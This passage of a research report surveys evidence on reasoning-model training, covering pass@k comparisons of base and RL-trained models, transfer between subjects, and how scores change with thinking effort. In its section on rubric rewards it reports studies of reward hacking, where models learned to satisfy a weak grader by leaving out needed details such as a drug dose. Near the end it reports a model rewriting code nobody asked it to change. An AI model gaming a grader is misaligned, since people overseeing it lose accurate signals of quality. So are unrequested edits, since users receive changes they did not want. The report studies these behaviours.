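The trained model is much better for getting a single answer, but the base model solves more problems when the user can make 256 attempts and recognise a correct one.

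Lucky guesses can raise pass@k when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. A high pass@k is therefore evidence of ability only if someone checks the reasoning or the test makes lucky answers very unlikely.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to open models, most with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model and its trained version received the same prompts, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but as k reached the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics test. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics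 questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Programming tasks and geometry problems with pictures gave similar results.

To see how much of this was luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on problems that the models rarely got right. Among the hardest problems that the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 24 of 25 had at least one correct chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, five of six did, excluding one unclear case. The samples are small, but the programming results support the finding, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

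The base model also solved almost all the AIME problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues calculated the probability of the trained model's answers under the base model and found that they resembled the answers the base model was most likely to write. They did this for only two problems, so this test is weak evidence on its own. They also tracked performance during a separate training run, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

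Six versions of the training algorithm gave nearly the same result. In each case, the trained model's score with one attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. So even if reinforcement learning can't add abilities the base model lacks, better training could still make models far more reliable.

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output stayed above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tried, so it could learn new patterns of reasoning this way. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that DeepSeek also got better results on small models by distilling from R1 than by applying the same reinforcement learning to them directly. But R1 got its own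 reasoning largely through reinforcement learning on a much bigger base model. Either that base model already contained the patterns at low probability, or training at that scale produced them, and experiments on small models cannot show which.

### Why training might narrow a model

GRPO raises the average reward and does not specifically preserve a low probability of success on any one problem. In the two-problem example above, losing problem B lowers the average far less than the gain on problem A raises it. The loss also tends to be permanent, because once every attempt at a problem fails, the problem no longer provides a training signal.

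In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) traced part of the narrowing to individual words. At many points in a solution, a base model has a small chance of writing "wait", "however" or "perhaps", which can start a new line of reasoning. They found that ordinary GRPO removes many of these chances. Most attempts at a hard problem fail, and GRPO makes every word in a failed attempt less likely, including a "wait" that might have led to the answer in another attempt. The model's output became more uniform, and its scores levelled off and eventually collapsed.

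This finding is compatible with the apparently conflicting result that R1-Zero wrote "wait" more often as it learned. Huang and colleagues found that the surviving uses of such words moved toward high probability, so a model can write "wait" regularly where it has learned to do so and rarely anywhere else.

Rewarding randomness in general made the collapse happen sooner, since it also encouraged irrelevant words like "cost" and "fine". Huang and colleagues instead protected only the unlikely words that the model still rated as plausible in context. With this change, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.17% on five mathematics tests, 2.66 points better than earlier methods, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for about 3,000 steps. Some of the narrowing therefore probably comes from particular algorithms. Yue and colleagues had tried a cruder remedy, raising the randomness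 of the trained model's output to match the base model's, but this recovered only a little of the lost coverage.

### Small improvements that multiply

Other researchers have found that trained models do gain abilities. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead of their base versions as the number of attempts per problem (k) increased, while the advantage of a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because the comparison stopped at 16 attempts and the base models in Yue's study often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. The result does suggest that findings from the smallest models may not carry over to larger ones.

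*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect new abilities from reinforcement learning even if it only strengthens old ones. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, and errors are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The model can now sometimes solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned a new kind of step.

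To test this, they invented tasks that were unlikely to appear in any training text. One task combines settings of a simplified cipher machine with three wheels. Each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25, and the model adds the letters wheel by wheel, starting again at A after Z. Adding B, B, C to A, C, Z gives B, D, B. The other three tasks involved coded positions on a line, knitting instructions that can cancel out, and moves of a Rubik's cube. The models saw only single operations during training and were then tested on sequences of two to five.

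Wang and colleagues identified the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts. After only 100 training steps, the model solved 22.6% of these problems at least 12.5% of the time, with an average success rate of about 60% on that subset. The trained models did better than the base models at every number of attempts per problem (k) up to 128. Success on whole problems closely followed the product of the success rates on each problem's individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Wang and colleagues cite 2025 papers by Yuan and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues as further evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

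Despite the improvement, the Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while the Qwen models mostly kept these skills. Yue and colleagues found similar losses. Wang and colleagues explain both results by saying that training for the highest average performance can make a model worse at some individual problems.

Part of the disagreement is over how many failed attempts are enough to conclude that a model can't solve a problem. Failing 128 times in a row shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is below about 2.3%. In the five-step example, a base model with a 0.24% chance would usually fail all 128 attempts, but with 1,024 attempts it would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. Solving the problem would therefore count as a new ability by Wang and colleagues' definition and an old one by Yue and colleagues' test, even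 for the same model.

The choice of definition matters less for longer procedures. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a thousand steps without an error about four times in 100,000, so even 1,024 attempts would give it only about a 4% chance of a single success. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed on 37% of its first attempts. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and a model that notices a mistake can go back and correct it. But the chains that matter for extended thinking are long, so a modest improvement in reliability can make an unusable procedure usable. Measured by pass@k, the model would then be solving problems that had been out of reach, even if every step was familiar.

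This route requires the model to know the steps and how to combine them. Unlike the made-up tasks, contest problems usually don't specify which operations to carry out or in what order, and working out how to break the problem down may be most of the difficulty. Wang and colleagues also trained and tested on the same four systems, so it is unclear whether the improvement carries over to other subjects.

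### Changes inside the network

Researchers can also look for new ability in the network itself. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) examined attention heads, the separate attention units in each layer. Training does not add heads, because the model's design fixes their number, but it can change which ones matter for a task. The researchers compared the most influential connections in a model before and after training and called a head "emergent" if it became important only after training.

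When the model learned by imitating written reasoning, many attention heads became important and most stayed important. With GRPO, heads gained and lost importance as the reward rose and fell, and far fewer were important at the end. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of what the base model already has, while imitation adds more new mechanisms. Yue and colleagues' results show a similar contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation.

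Tests of whether these heads do the reasoning gave mixed results. Park and colleagues switched off five to ten emergent heads in two models distilled from R1. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, every score fell, including from 26.6% to 16.6% on the 2025 AIME. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the score on the 2024 AIME rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so these changes amount to three and four problems. They also took heads that had emerged during GRPO training and changed their strength in the model from before that training. These heads seemed to help on some tests and hurt on others. Halving the strength of one group cut the AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3% but raised the score on an easier mathematics set from 56% to 63%. The contrast between the training methods is informative, but the evidence that any particular heads provide a new ability is weak.

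### From small open models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and many used short training runs. R1-Zero's base model has 671 billion parameters, and its training ran for 10,400 steps, compared with 100 in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. A larger model starts with more partial skills, so it can get a first success to learn from on more problems. Longer training also gives it more chances to build on each improvement. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale training would eventually extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. They also suggest that training in which a model acts, sees the result and tries again could supply experience that single written answers do not.

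A problem that a model never solves gives no reward signal, and small improvements per step multiply, whatever the model's size. But the finding that base models overtake trained ones comes from particular models, tests and algorithms. It is good evidence that reinforcement learning on small models, as researchers practised it in early 2025, mostly made existing ability more reliable, but much weaker evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

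The comparison is also getting harder to interpret. DeepSeek's base model was trained on text that included answers by other language models, and newer web text contains more of them. A base model trained on the written reasoning of earlier reasoning models may solve a problem in one of a thousand attempts because of reinforcement learning that another company did years before. The ability would then count as "already in the base model", even though reinforcement learning originally produced it.

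Yue and colleagues' test requires a model's base version, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release for their leading models. DeepSeek published the weights of both R1-Zero and its base, so outsiders can run the test on them. Giving each model 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in one year's AIME would take about 31,000 attempts per model, less than 1% of the number made during R1-Zero's training.

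## Transfer experiments from mathematics and code to other subjects

Practice in mathematics may help a company's reasoning model do well on law exams, but the company may also have trained the model on law. Transfer experiments remove this doubt because the researchers choose the training problems themselves and test the model on subjects they left out. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether reasoning training helps only in the subjects it covers.

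As with R1-Zero, a base model's low starting score can still make the gain look larger than it is. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a base model scored 13% on 500 mathematics problems, largely because it didn't follow the requested answer format. Its score rose to 55% after training to imitate worked examples of a different mathematical task, and then to 65% after reinforcement learning. Part of the first gain came from better formatting, so the ten points gained after reinforcement learning are better evidence of transfer.

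### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open reasoning models with the models they came from. They used four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning (programming, science, planning and health-care exams) and four of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Their measure of transfer is:

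transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A rise from 20% to 30% is a relative gain of 50%. An index of 100 means the other scores grew by the same proportion as the mathematics scores, and a negative index means the other scores fell.

For tasks that need little reasoning, all nine models trained on worked solutions had a negative index, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning had a positive one. This comparison isn't quite fair, because most of the nine started as assistants that already followed instructions well and could lose some of that ability, whereas the other six all started as base models.

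Huan and colleagues therefore trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in both ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger model's correct solutions, and the other practised with a reward for correct final answers. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Base model | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
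| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (health-care exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The two copies became about equally good at contest mathematics, but the one that imitated solutions got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. The other copy improved on every test in the table.

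The size of that improvement is less certain. The model's index for other reasoning is about 80, but most of this comes from the planning test. The base model scored 10.7% on that test's multiple-choice questions, which is probably below chance, so it may have been answering in the wrong format. Recalculating the index without the planning test gives about 15. The index for tasks that need little reasoning also drops, from 29 to about 5, without CoQA. The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming are more convincing. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics kept a model's other skills in better balance than imitation did, but it added little outside mathematics.

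Reinforcement learning probably does less damage because the model learns from its own attempts, which changes it less. Huan and colleagues asked both copies to write a resignation email and counted the tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. The reinforcement-learning copy's email had 14 such tokens. The imitating copy's had 158, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", because it had learned to second-guess itself and kept doing so on a task that this only hindered.

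### Subjects that need their own training

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compiled *Guru*, a dataset of 92,000 problems with checkable answers, for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. It covers six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables. They trained base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time and tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved considerably after training on other subjects. Scores on logic puzzles, program prediction and table questions improved mainly when the models had trained on the same subject.

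Difficulty also affected transfer. Training on other subjects readily improved scores on easier mathematics and programming tests, but it improved AIME scores much less and scores on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles hardly at all. Choosing harder mathematics problems for training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered its score on HumanEval, an easy programming test, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

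Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so that further training on almost anything brought this knowledge out. They did not measure what was in the original training data, but their explanation fits earlier findings, which they cite, that even random rewards can improve the mathematics of Qwen models, the family they used. The effect is much weaker in other families. Improvement in mathematics after training on another subject is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a general method.

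*When Domains Interact* (2026) found much the same with a newer Qwen model. Training on any of four subjects improved its mathematics, but improvement in logic and puzzles depended on training on those same subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports improvement in nine of twelve cases where a model was trained on one subject and tested on another, but there mathematics was the most useful subject to train on, and training on database queries made mathematics worse. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), such conflicts can often be explained by how well the base model already suits the test subject.

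Cheng and colleagues also trained models, called Guru, on all six subjects together. Over 17 tests, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3%, compared with 35.4% for the best similar open model, and their larger one averaged 54.2%, compared with 47.5%. The biggest difference was on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house and owns which pet. The smaller Guru model scored 39.4% on new zebra puzzles, while three rival models, trained mostly on mathematics and science, scored 1% or less. The Guru models also stayed ahead of their base models on these puzzles when both had many attempts, so reinforcement learning seems to have added an ability in this case.

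Two of the 17 tests were outside the six training subjects. On these, the smaller Guru model scored slightly below its best competitor, while the larger one tied on one test and scored about six points higher on the other. Most of the extra breadth came from training on more subjects.

The results for law, finance and medicine are mostly discouraging. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models whose developers had published the training data. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the training subjects and lowered it by 3.2 points elsewhere. The models varied widely (one programming model gained 30 points in its training subject and lost 23 elsewhere), but twelve of the 18 got worse outside their training subjects. Models trained on mathematics or code usually improved at both, but on average gained nothing in the group of tests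 that included law, finance and medicine.

Hu and colleagues then ran their own training on 40,000 problems from a single area. Training on mathematics or code again made the model worse at knowledge-heavy subjects. Surprisingly, training on knowledge-heavy questions also made it worse at those subjects, although it improved the model's mathematics. At least for a model this small, training on a subject does not always improve performance in it.

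That model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to imitate R1's long reasoning. If reasoning habits are what transfers to other subjects, the model had them before the experiment began, and the comparison could detect only the effect of more practice. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model, accuracy rose by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. The gain elsewhere is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if the first model had already made the easier gains before the experiment.

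### Rewards for answers that a program cannot check

A developer who wants to train a model on medicine or writing needs another source of rewards. One option is a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. A second model, the grader, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the total becomes the reward. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a variant for writing in which the grader compares two pieces instead of scoring each separately. Another option is a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between answers that scores new answers.

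Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. In mathematics, for example, a rubric can penalise a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining checked answers for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

A model can learn to satisfy the grader without improving its answers. For example, a rubric for a question about a child's fever might require a medicine and a dose by weight. A careless grader may give full credit for naming the medicine alone, and training will then favour answers that leave out the dose. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found errors of this kind in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained with one grader and had three leading models from different companies check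 the results. When the training grader was weak, the reward rose a great deal, but the three checking models did not confirm the improvement.

Stronger graders reduced the problem, but judges who saw no rubric still sometimes preferred the earlier answers. The trained models covered more of the rubric's points but became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A rising rubric score in medicine is therefore much weaker evidence of ability than a rising score in mathematics, where the answer is right or wrong.

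Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer in both directions. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the kind of reward. The last column below shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers over a reference model's, corrected for length. All figures are percentages.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME, 2024 to 2026 | HumanEval (programming) | Open-ended requests |
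|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Half of each, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 |

Training on chat, with no answer key, improved performance in mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics also improved chat, but much less. A wider range of checkable questions didn't close the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects scored 30.3% on open-ended requests. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but ranked the models it compared in the same order.

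The results suggest that some of the gain credited to training on mathematics can come from almost any kind of training. Training on as few as 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH-500 score to 76.4%. However, these models answered in at most 3,072 tokens with thinking mode off, so the results may not hold for long chains of thought.

### More environments and larger models

Developers also train models in simulated environments, such as a mock online shop, where the model uses tools and a program checks whether it reached the goal. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training in one environment greatly improved performance there and often reduced it in others. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that a general agent needs practice in environments with different rules, because more tasks under the same rules won't prepare it for a change in the rules.

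Experiments with more varied training mostly support this. In *EnvFactory* (2026), models of three sizes got better at unfamiliar tool-use tasks as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The second increase helped less, but it added only ten environments. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 artificial programming problems of four kinds with training on 25,000 real contest problems, and the smaller, more varied set produced better results on mathematics tests. *Gym-V* (2026) found that training on some categories of visual tasks improved performance on many others, while training on geometry helped least and made performance on some categories worse. Training on one game that lasted many turns helped little with other such games.

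The evidence on model size is less consistent. Cheng and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern at 32 billion parameters as at 7 billion, except that training on other subjects modestly improved the larger model's answers to questions about tables. Hu and colleagues found that larger models improved more in the subjects they practised than in others. By contrast, *EnvScaler* (2026) reports that larger models found better strategies during reinforcement learning, while the strategies small models found often failed in new environments. So far, varied training has improved transfer more consistently than larger model size has, but these experiments only go up to 32 billion parameters, far below the size of R1.

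### Breadth one subject at a time, or general habits

The computer scientist Andrew Ng argues in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that developers now add abilities piece by piece. He says training on the public web gave models a broad start, but once a laboratory has used nearly all of it, progress in a niche of finance or health care takes laborious work on data for that niche. Developers may build many simulated environments to teach a model to use a web browser. A person needs far less text and practice and still handles a wider range of tasks. Ng still expects rapid progress, because piecemeal improvements add up and models do generalise to some extent.

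The opposing view is that reinforcement learning teaches habits that are useful in almost any subject, such as checking a result, going back after a mistake and splitting a problem into parts. Mathematics would then be a convenient subject for learning them. The gains in science and programming that Huan and colleagues reported fit this view, as does the improvement in mathematics from chat prompts. But these habits are not enough if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Rereading an argument about a contract will not supply a statute that the model never learned. The habits can also do harm, as checking did in the resignation email.

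For small open models, the evidence favours Ng on difficult and unfamiliar tasks. The general part of the gain seems to come early and to help most where the base model was already capable. The models needed separate training for zebra puzzles and for environments with new rules.

A decisive experiment would test models on a subject missing from both the base model's training text and the later training, perhaps puzzles with invented rules. Researchers would train copies of the model on 5, 10, 20 and 40 other subjects, keeping the total number of problems the same, and record each copy's score on the new subject and how much practice it needed to master that subject. If general habits drive the gain, scores should rise and the practice needed should fall as the number of subjects grows. If the piecemeal account is right, both should stay roughly flat. Measuring the practice needed comes close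 to measuring intelligence as Chollet defines it. Another set of copies, trained on the same subjects to answer without written working, would show how much of any improvement depended on thinking.

Nobody outside the companies that make the leading models can run transfer experiments on them, because the companies don't publish their training data. A high score in law from GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 might reflect general habits of reasoning, or training on thousands of legal problems with rubrics written by lawyers.

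## Comparing one model with more and less thinking

Outsiders can't retrain GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, but they can give one model the same questions at several thinking settings and compare the scores. The weights are the same in every run, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the setting.

Comparing two different models doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because they also differ in size, training data and much else. In September, GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score for knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). Astra wrote 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000. Someone who compared only these two models would conclude that extra thinking doesn't improve performance.

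The weak point of this design is its baseline. A model trained to think may be unusually bad at answering without thinking, which makes the gain from thinking look too large. GPT-5.2 behaved like this on the counting task that Tomlinson and colleagues gave it. The gain can also look too small, because a model with thinking off can still reason in its visible reply. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this. With thinking off, its answers were still about twice as long as those of the model it was probably built from.

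Claude Opus 4.5 accepts both a thinking token budget and an effort setting. According to Anthropic, the budget sets the depth of thinking, while effort affects the whole response. A comparison of effort settings may therefore also vary the length of the reply.

### How fast accuracy rises

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's logarithmic curve on the 2024 AIME was typical of early reasoning models. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compares several published curves and finds that accuracy often climbs from about 20% to about 80% when the computation per answer grows a hundredfold. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, so each doubling adds roughly nine percentage points. Some models level off earlier, and every curve must flatten as it nears 100%.

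More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, which covers five effort settings:

| Effort | Intelligence Index | Output tokens for the whole index, millions | Minutes per task | Seconds until the answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 | 37 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 | 97 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 | 200 |

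Going from low to medium adds nine points with less than double the tokens, while going from medium to max adds five with triple the tokens. So the returns shrink faster than a logarithmic curve would predict, at least on this mixture of tests. This may be partly because many of the tasks involve long sequences of tool calls, where a mistake or a missing fact can matter more than how deeply the model reasons at any one step.

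Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar pattern on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of the document Anthropic released with the model, lists scores of 43.0%, 48.4%, 53.2%, 55.4% and 54.7% from the lowest effort to the highest. The rise of about 12 points over the first four effort levels is too large to be chance, though the small drop at the highest level could be chance.

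More thinking doesn't always raise the score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six thinking settings. Astra scored 35.2% at "none" and 17.5% at "low", and then its score rose steadily to 62.7% at "max". Even at "none" the model could write notes and carry them from move to move, so this is not a test of answering in a single pass. When the harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests, letting it reuse earlier work, most of the difference between settings disappeared, and all of them scored between 96.7% and 99.9%.

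A single score for a model is incomplete because the score depends on the spending. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes three ways to report results: the score at a fixed level of spending, the score at the point where more spending hardly helps, and the spending needed to reach a fixed score. The first can hide a difference between two models when the spending is high enough for both to do nearly everything right. The second doesn't work if the score keeps rising with more spending.

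### One long chain or many attempts

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA by combining long chains of thought with 256 parallel attempts. If every attempt had used its full 64,000 tokens, a single question would have taken about 16 million tokens. That would cost roughly $410 at the $25 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.

In that experiment, Anthropic found that choosing answers with a trained scoring model kept raising the score after a majority vote stopped helping. A vote can still be worthwhile. It added about nine points to R1-Zero's AIME score, using several times the computation. By Ord's rule of thumb, doubling the length of a single chain of thought might have added as much, although R1-Zero was already near the top of the scale, where that rule no longer holds.

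Parallel attempts save time because they can all run at once and the user waits only for the slowest, whereas the steps of a long chain must run in order. But parallel attempts don't make any single chain of reasoning longer, and they are of little use without a way to recognise a good answer, such as a programmer's full set of tests. Someone asking for legal advice usually has no such check. For questions like that, a longer chain may be the only practical way to use more computation, if longer reasoning helps with them at all.

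### Which tasks gain

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest early evidence on whether a chain of thought improves accuracy. The researchers searched 4,642 papers from three research conferences for experiments that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, and found 1,218 comparisons in 110 papers. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (which a program could solve by manipulating symbols), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all other categories, accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

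They then ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets and saw the same division. The gain reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, the school word problems, and 41.6 on MATH, a set of contest problems. Scores on questions about common sense, language and reading comprehension barely improved. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

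Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Written steps mostly helped the models carry out calculations they had already set up. When a model wrote the plan as formal instructions and an ordinary solver program executed them, the results were better than when the model did both. Much of what thinking added in 2024 was therefore work that a solver already did more reliably. It's hard to call that a step toward general intelligence, except that the model could set up the calculation from a description in plain language.

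These models wrote out steps because a prompt asked them to, before training models to reason at length was common. The comparison also gave chain-of-thought answers more computation than direct answers. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair test would give both the same amount, for example by combining direct answers to several versions of the prompt.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, asks whether the number of dependent steps explains the pattern. The study tested three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and limited most direct answers to 32 tokens. Writing out steps added 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH, but only 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. On GSM8K, the largest model, answering directly, solved 53.8% of problems with two or three steps and 18.0% of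 those with four to six. When it wrote out the steps, it solved 94.8% and 91.5%.

Accuracy with written steps barely dropped on the longer problems, which suggests that misreading wasn't the main reason they were harder. Changing the names and numbers left the gap about the same size, so memorised answers don't explain it either.

Other parts of the study are weaker. Kurtulush sorted whole tests into theoretical classes such as TC0 by judgement, and a second model's labels for individual questions agreed poorly with that sorting (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, against a target of 0.7). Direct answers on the science questions were already 82% to 95% correct, which left little room for improvement, and the models may have seen those questions in training. The programming results look unreliable. With direct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 12 points higher than the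 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, and writing steps lowered the smaller model's score by 29 points. Kurtulush explains neither result. The design also can't separate the effect of sequential steps from that of extra computation, as Kurtulush acknowledges. The study is decent evidence that small models answering directly fail more often as arithmetic gets longer, but it can't establish that depth explains where thinking helps in general.

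Reasoning models may gain from more thinking on a wider range of tasks than the models of 2024 did. Ord estimates that longer answers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on GPQA by 15 points, and Opus 4.7 gained 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam. But GPQA contains a lot of physics and chemistry, much of it calculation, and a large share of Humanity's Last Exam is mathematics, so neither result shows a gain in recalling facts. The effort figures for Astra combine many kinds of work, so they can't show whether the old division still holds for writing, vision or social judgement. Scores by subject at each effort level would show this, and any company that sells a reasoning model could produce them in a few days.

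Models are also getting better at working without written steps. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, says the amount of reasoning models can do in a single forward pass appears to be growing exponentially. Citing the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, it adds that more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to increase the number of steps a model can fit into a pass. Making models larger might. Some problems that needed a long chain of written steps in 2024 may therefore need a short one now, or none, so a small gain from thinking on an old test can just mean that the test is now too easy for the model.

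### When longer thinking lowers the score

Longer reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to elicit this error. In one, where the correct answer is always two, the model must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange and includes as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of program code.

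Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking. As the researchers asked for more thinking, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the numerical distractions and to about 80% with the code. Claude often reached the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant material, apparently because it tried to use everything in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by the numerical distractions. It had trouble when the question resembled a famous paradox, but did better when extra distractions made the resemblance less obvious. Gema and colleagues suspect that the familiar wording led o3 to treat the question as a hard problem.

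The researchers measured the effect in two ways, which support different conclusions. They first requested a certain amount of thinking, as in the results for Opus 4. They then let the model choose, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Only in this second set-up did DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five numerical distractions fall from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. As in any comparison by length, a long answer can be a symptom of the error rather than its cause, so the results with a requested length are better evidence of harm. On zebra puzzles, for example, o3-mini's longer answers were worse when it chose the length, but it did better when the researchers asked for more thinking.

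The models had a different problem when predicting students' grades from several facts about them. Some started with a sensible guess about which facts mattered, but with more thinking they switched to plausible but misleading ones. Including a few worked examples in the prompt mostly corrected this. Longer thinking did no harm on standard arithmetic tests, so the failures seem to occur only when the prompt contains something the model is likely to overthink.

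Newer models still lose accuracy at the highest settings on some tests. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly lower at max than at the setting below it on two programming benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*. Cheng-Yuan Lee, a developer of the coding test FrontierCode, described a task in which Opus 5 fixed a bug at the lowest setting by changing a single character. At the second-highest setting, it also rewrote 34 lines of code around the bug. FrontierCode counts unrequested changes as errors. According to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, that model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort rather than max.

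These losses are much smaller than the ones Gema and colleagues produced, but the tests are different, so we can't tell from them whether a 2026 model would still be distracted by irrelevant numbers. Adaptive thinking should help with easy questions because the model can skip the thinking. But the model has to recognise that a question is easy, and it was this recognition that failed on the fruit question.

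### What thinking costs

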